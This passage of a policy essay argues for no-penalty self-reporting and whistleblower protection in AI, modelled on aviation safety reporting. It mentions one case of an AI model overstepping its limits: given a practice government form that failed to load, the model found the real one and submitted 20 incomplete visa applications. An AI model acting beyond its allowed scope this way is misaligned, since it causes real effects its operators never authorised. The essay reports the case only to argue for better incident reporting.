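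The timing would help her show that her objections were a contributing factor in her dismissal. But SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophe wouldn't apply to erotica, so she would need reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break some law, such as one protecting children. OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone. Neither side has made clear in public whether the colleague complained before or after she objected to the launch, which would matter a great deal.

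Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued xAI and SpaceX in California in June 2026, seeking compensation and punitive damages. He alleges that xAI dismissed him for repeatedly warning that it was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he lost his job in September 2025, before a planned presentation about safety to the company's leaders. A law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, adds that his warnings covered discrimination, misinformation and help with weapons, and that he says he forfeited equity.

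If his account is right, xAI's leaders knew about his concerns, and the timing counts against the company. It could still try to prove that it dismissed him for another reason. There seems to be no ruling on his claims yet. SB 53 took effect more than three months after his dismissal, so he will probably have to show that he was reporting a violation of the law and not just a danger.

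## Punishing violations without silencing people who report mistakes

Legislators mostly wrote whistleblower laws for workers who notice somebody else's wrongdoing. But the person who knows most about a fault has often helped cause it, as Andrew Siemaszko did when he drafted the misleading table of nozzles at Davis-Besse. Suppose an editor at Joan's company accidentally dropped the 11 trials while merging two drafts, and realises it the next morning. She could get the safety report corrected before anyone relies on it. But if she might be fined or lose her licence or career over the omission, she may say nothing and hope that nobody checks.

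Protection from retaliation restrains only an engineer's employer, so a regulator or prosecutor could still punish her for her part in a mistake she reports. In 2007 Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker at UBS, told American officials how the bank helped rich clients evade tax. Prosecutors charged him, saying he had hidden his own dealings with his biggest client, and in 2009 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. The US tax authority later paid him a reward of $104 million.

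### What it costs to own up

A simple sum shows the conflict. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let *q* be the chance that somebody discovers the editor's mistake anyway, and *F* the penalty she would then face. Staying silent costs her *qF* on average. If she reports it, she faces *G*, the penalty after reporting, plus *c*, the cost of any retaliation. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if

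*G* + *c* < *qF*.

If *q* is 0.2 and *F* is 100, silence costs her 20. The cost of reporting depends on which safeguards she has.

| Safeguards | Penalty after reporting (*G*) | Retaliation (*c*) | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 130 | 20 |
| Immunity alone | 0 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Protection from retaliation alone | 100 | 10 | 110 | 20 |
| Both | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

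Engineers are better off reporting a mistake than staying silent only if they are protected from retaliation and also face a much lower penalty. Even with that protection, the penalty after reporting would have to fall by more than 90%, to below 10.

Harsher punishment can discourage reporting. If the law doubled the penalty to 200 for everyone, an engineer would expect to lose 40 by staying silent and 230 by reporting without safeguards, so the gap would grow from 110 to 190. But if the law doubled the penalty only for those who stay silent, an engineer with immunity alone would expect to lose 30 by reporting, which is less than the 40 from staying silent. Better inspections would have the same effect by raising *q*.

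This calculation leaves out a lot, including what the editor gains if the release goes ahead on time. She may also report because her conscience bothers her, or stay silent out of loyalty to the colleague who merged the drafts with her. She can't know *q*, and most people don't calculate like this at all. Still, a safety system shouldn't depend on staff who are willing to ruin themselves to report a mistake.

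### How pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way of telling pilots at other airlines.

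The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 but soon handed the running of it to NASA, which can't take away anyone's licence. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its role in investigating and punishing pilots would discourage them from trusting the programme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) started work in April 1976.

Anyone can report a hazard or a mistake to NASA. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA uses if it has questions. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA then time-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, so the reporter has the only proof of who wrote the report. NASA also deletes anything in the report that might identify the people involved.

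That proof matters because the FAA may learn of the mistake in some other way, for example from a controller. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the skill to fly.
- The FAA hasn't found her in violation during the previous five years.
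- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she noticed it or should have.

The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports about crimes, which NASA sends to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports about accidents, which it sends to accident investigators and the FAA, both with the names left in. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

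NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and now generally gets over 10,000 a month. Airline and air taxi pilots sent more than half of the reports in February 2026, and mechanics sent 260. Analysts read each report, and NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard. It publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter and keeps a public database of reports without names.

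The waiver was broader at first. When the FAA proposed to narrow it in 1979, critics warned Congress of "a return to ignorance". Pilots kept reporting, which suggests a limited waiver can be enough to keep reports coming.

### The line between error and recklessness

The principle behind these rules is called just culture. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs reporting in European aviation, defines it as a culture in which people aren't punished for acts or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts aren't tolerated.

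It can be hard to decide whether a mistake was inadvertent. In 1979 a Western Airlines crew bound for Sheridan, Wyoming, landed in the wrong town. The captain, Lowell Ferguson, claimed the FAA's waiver, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1982 that his mistake wasn't inadvertent, because he had chosen not to check his position with the equipment he had. The judges compared someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee with someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table. The second person doesn't mean to spill the coffee either, but chose to leave the cup where it could easily fall.

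By that standard, the editor who lost a paragraph in a merge would get a waiver, but she might not if she had chosen to skip the comparison with the test record because it was slow. The European rule is more lenient. It withdraws protection for wilful misconduct, or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional care that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. An editor who skipped one check would probably keep her protection under this rule. I think this threshold is better, because people have to decide whether to report before they know how a court will describe what they did.

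The European rules also differ from the American ones in who has duties and who is protected. Pilots, mechanics, controllers and people who design aircraft must personally report certain serious events within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. The employer may not punish the author of a report, or colleagues mentioned in it, for what it contains. In the US, the ASRS waiver binds the FAA but not the airline.

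European authorities should not bring proceedings over an unintended violation that they learned of only from a report, though national criminal law can override this. Injured people can still sue if national law allows it. Someone who deliberately fails to report an event they had a duty to report can lose protection and face a penalty, even if a colleague reports it. These rules lower *G* and *c* in the sum for people who report and raise *F* for people who hide things.

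### Do these systems work?

The best evidence that immunity increases reporting comes from Denmark. In 2001 it changed its law so that air traffic controllers who reported an event within 72 hours would escape punishment, while those who failed to report could be fined. Naviair, the state company that employs them, had been receiving about 15 reports a year and received 980 in the first year of the new system. Reports of aircraft coming too close together roughly tripled, and it is very unlikely that the incidents themselves had tripled. Naviair also campaigned for the new system and asked for reports of minor events, so immunity doesn't explain the whole increase.

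Results for Europe as a whole are less dramatic. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) found that the number of reports reaching the EU's central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015, when the Regulation began to apply, to 291,458 in 2019. Growing air traffic presumably accounts for some of the increase.

It is harder to show that more reports lead to fewer accidents. Over roughly the same period, the accident rate in Europe fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights. The Commission thinks the Regulation probably contributed, but says it couldn't separate the Regulation's effect from that of everything else airlines and regulators were doing. NASA's newsletter similarly describes the accidents that ASRS has prevented as unknowable. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways. A government evaluation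 of one rail yard that joined early found that derailments and disciplinary cases had both fallen since it joined, but the evaluation covered only that yard. The main argument for these systems is that they provide better information, which is valuable even if nobody can measure how many lives it saves.

There is some evidence, though thin, that prosecutions reduce reporting. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers after two aircraft nearly collided at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998. Bert Ruitenberg, of the international controllers' federation, wrote that incident reports in the Netherlands then fell by about half. This is a single case without a comparison group, and his federation opposed such prosecutions. The EU Regulation is also based on the stated premise that fear of prosecution discourages reports, but it contains no measurement of the effect. I know of no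 study that measures how prosecuting engineers at Volkswagen or Boeing affected internal reporting there.

Even in aviation, the protection is patchy. The Commission found that 11 countries had failed to name the body meant to enforce just culture, and took legal action against them. It also found that in small organisations, colleagues could often work out who had reported something from the circumstances alone.

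### Existing proposals for AI

Several groups want to copy ASRS for AI. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards. ARI, an advocacy group, proposed a version in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) that would let people who file reports reveal their identity only to the hub's staff.

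The US government has now built part of this. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance covers near misses as well as cases in which an agent crosses the limits its operator set, and creates channels for reporting both. He gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version didn't load, the model found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.

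Other companies would benefit from knowing how that happened, including any mistake by the people who set up the test. But Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. His article mentions no waiver in the guidance that would reassure anyone considering such a report.

Industry has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, belong to the alliance behind it, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would send a confidential report within four business days if an AI system broke into someone else's computers or leaked confidential information, and would also report some near misses. Where appropriate, they would publish the basic facts within 30 days. They would also have to preserve the agent's logs. The Linux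 Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the aim as learning, not blame. But SAFE offers companies no formal legal protection, and since companies do the reporting, it would do little to help an engineer whose employer wants to keep an incident quiet.

### What an AI version would need

Whoever receives reports of mistakes should have no power to punish and no reason to protect the company. California's Attorney General is the wrong person for an editor to tell about a mistake, because the same office could sue over it. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that when the same people run a system, regulate it and investigate its failures, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. NIST doesn't fine companies, and it has staff who would understand a report of 11 failures in 200 trials. Engineers on work visas might be less willing to confide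 in the National Security Agency, which has a role in the new federal channels.

Removing names won't be enough. NASA can hide one airline pilot among thousands, but only a few people at Joan's company worked on the safety report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests replacing narrative text with broad categories, each containing enough reports to hide individuals. That would protect the editor, but other companies would learn very little from "result omitted from report". The recipient could instead keep the full account and publish it months later, together with similar cases from other companies. Since colleagues may identify her anyway, the law would also have to forbid her employer from punishing her, as EU law does.

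That would be a significant change for AI companies. If Jasmine Wang's account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her over an email that she opened by accident and promptly admitted opening. A European airline that dismissed an employee over a similar mistake, reported through its safety system, would probably have broken the rules.

A waiver for AI should also say exactly what it covers. It could spare anyone from punishment who reports an unintended omission or testing error within, say, 10 days of noticing it, if she keeps the evidence and helps to correct the record. The regulator could still record the violation. The waiver would have to bind every authority that could punish her, and California can't bind federal prosecutors. So Congress would have to write it, or at least persuade the Justice Department to respect it.

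The waiver should not cover concealment. A manager who cut the 11 trials to mislead readers should not get it by reporting herself on the ninth day, and an editor who found her honest mistake but hid it for a month should lose it. Investigators must also keep access to the original logs and emails. Otherwise a company could send its worst records to the confidential system and then claim that nobody else may see them. American hospitals have made such claims about records that state law required them to keep anyway.

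It can be worth making deals even with people who deliberately hid something, because they may be the only witnesses. American competition law gives immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, and can extend it to the company's staff. Miller (2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose after the government made this offer more generous in 1993, then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if companies had become more afraid to form cartels. A prosecutor could offer a similar deal to the first person who reveals that an AI company falsified its tests, but should negotiate it case by case and keep it separate from any system for reporting honest mistakes.

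### Does immunity let companies off?

Many of the AI proposals would protect companies as well as people. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests shielding developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from another think tank, GovAI, recommends piloting such "safe harbours" to encourage candid and early reports. GovAI would combine them with compulsory reporting of near misses and independent investigations of serious ones. It notes that Californian officials thought even the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for compulsory reporting.

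The obvious objection is that a company could confess, pay nothing and carry on. A separate FAA programme, described in guidance from the FAA (2009), allows the agency to forgo fines against companies that disclose their own violations. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying them for several more days. The programme had become a way to avoid grounding aircraft. It took two whistleblowers, both FAA inspectors, to expose this to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

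Legislators can avoid much of this danger by giving the waiver to individuals but not to their employer. The company would still have to pay its fine and fix the fault, and injured people could still sue it. But a company facing a large fine has more reason to discourage its staff from reporting. Reducing the fine for companies that disclose promptly and prove they have fixed the fault seems a reasonable compromise, as long as a regulator checks the fix before the model goes back into use.

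Confidentiality can also protect companies too much. A pilot writing for CircleID asks "safe for whom?" about SAFE and argues that embarrassment and commercial inconvenience shouldn't count as reasons to withhold information. ASRS keeps individual reports confidential but makes its database and newsletter public. A reporting system for AI could also publish most lessons, withholding only the details that would help an attacker.

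The state gives up less by waiving penalties for individuals than it seems to. In the sum, it would collect a penalty from only one in five people who stay silent, so it gives up 20 on average with each waiver, not 100. In return, it learns of a fault it would usually have missed. The editor might be slightly less careful if she knew she could report a slip without being penalised, but she could use the waiver only once every five years if the law copied the FAA's condition. Because hardly any AI law yet punishes individual engineers, legislators who want to introduce such penalties could include the waiver in the same bill, before staff have learned to keep quiet.
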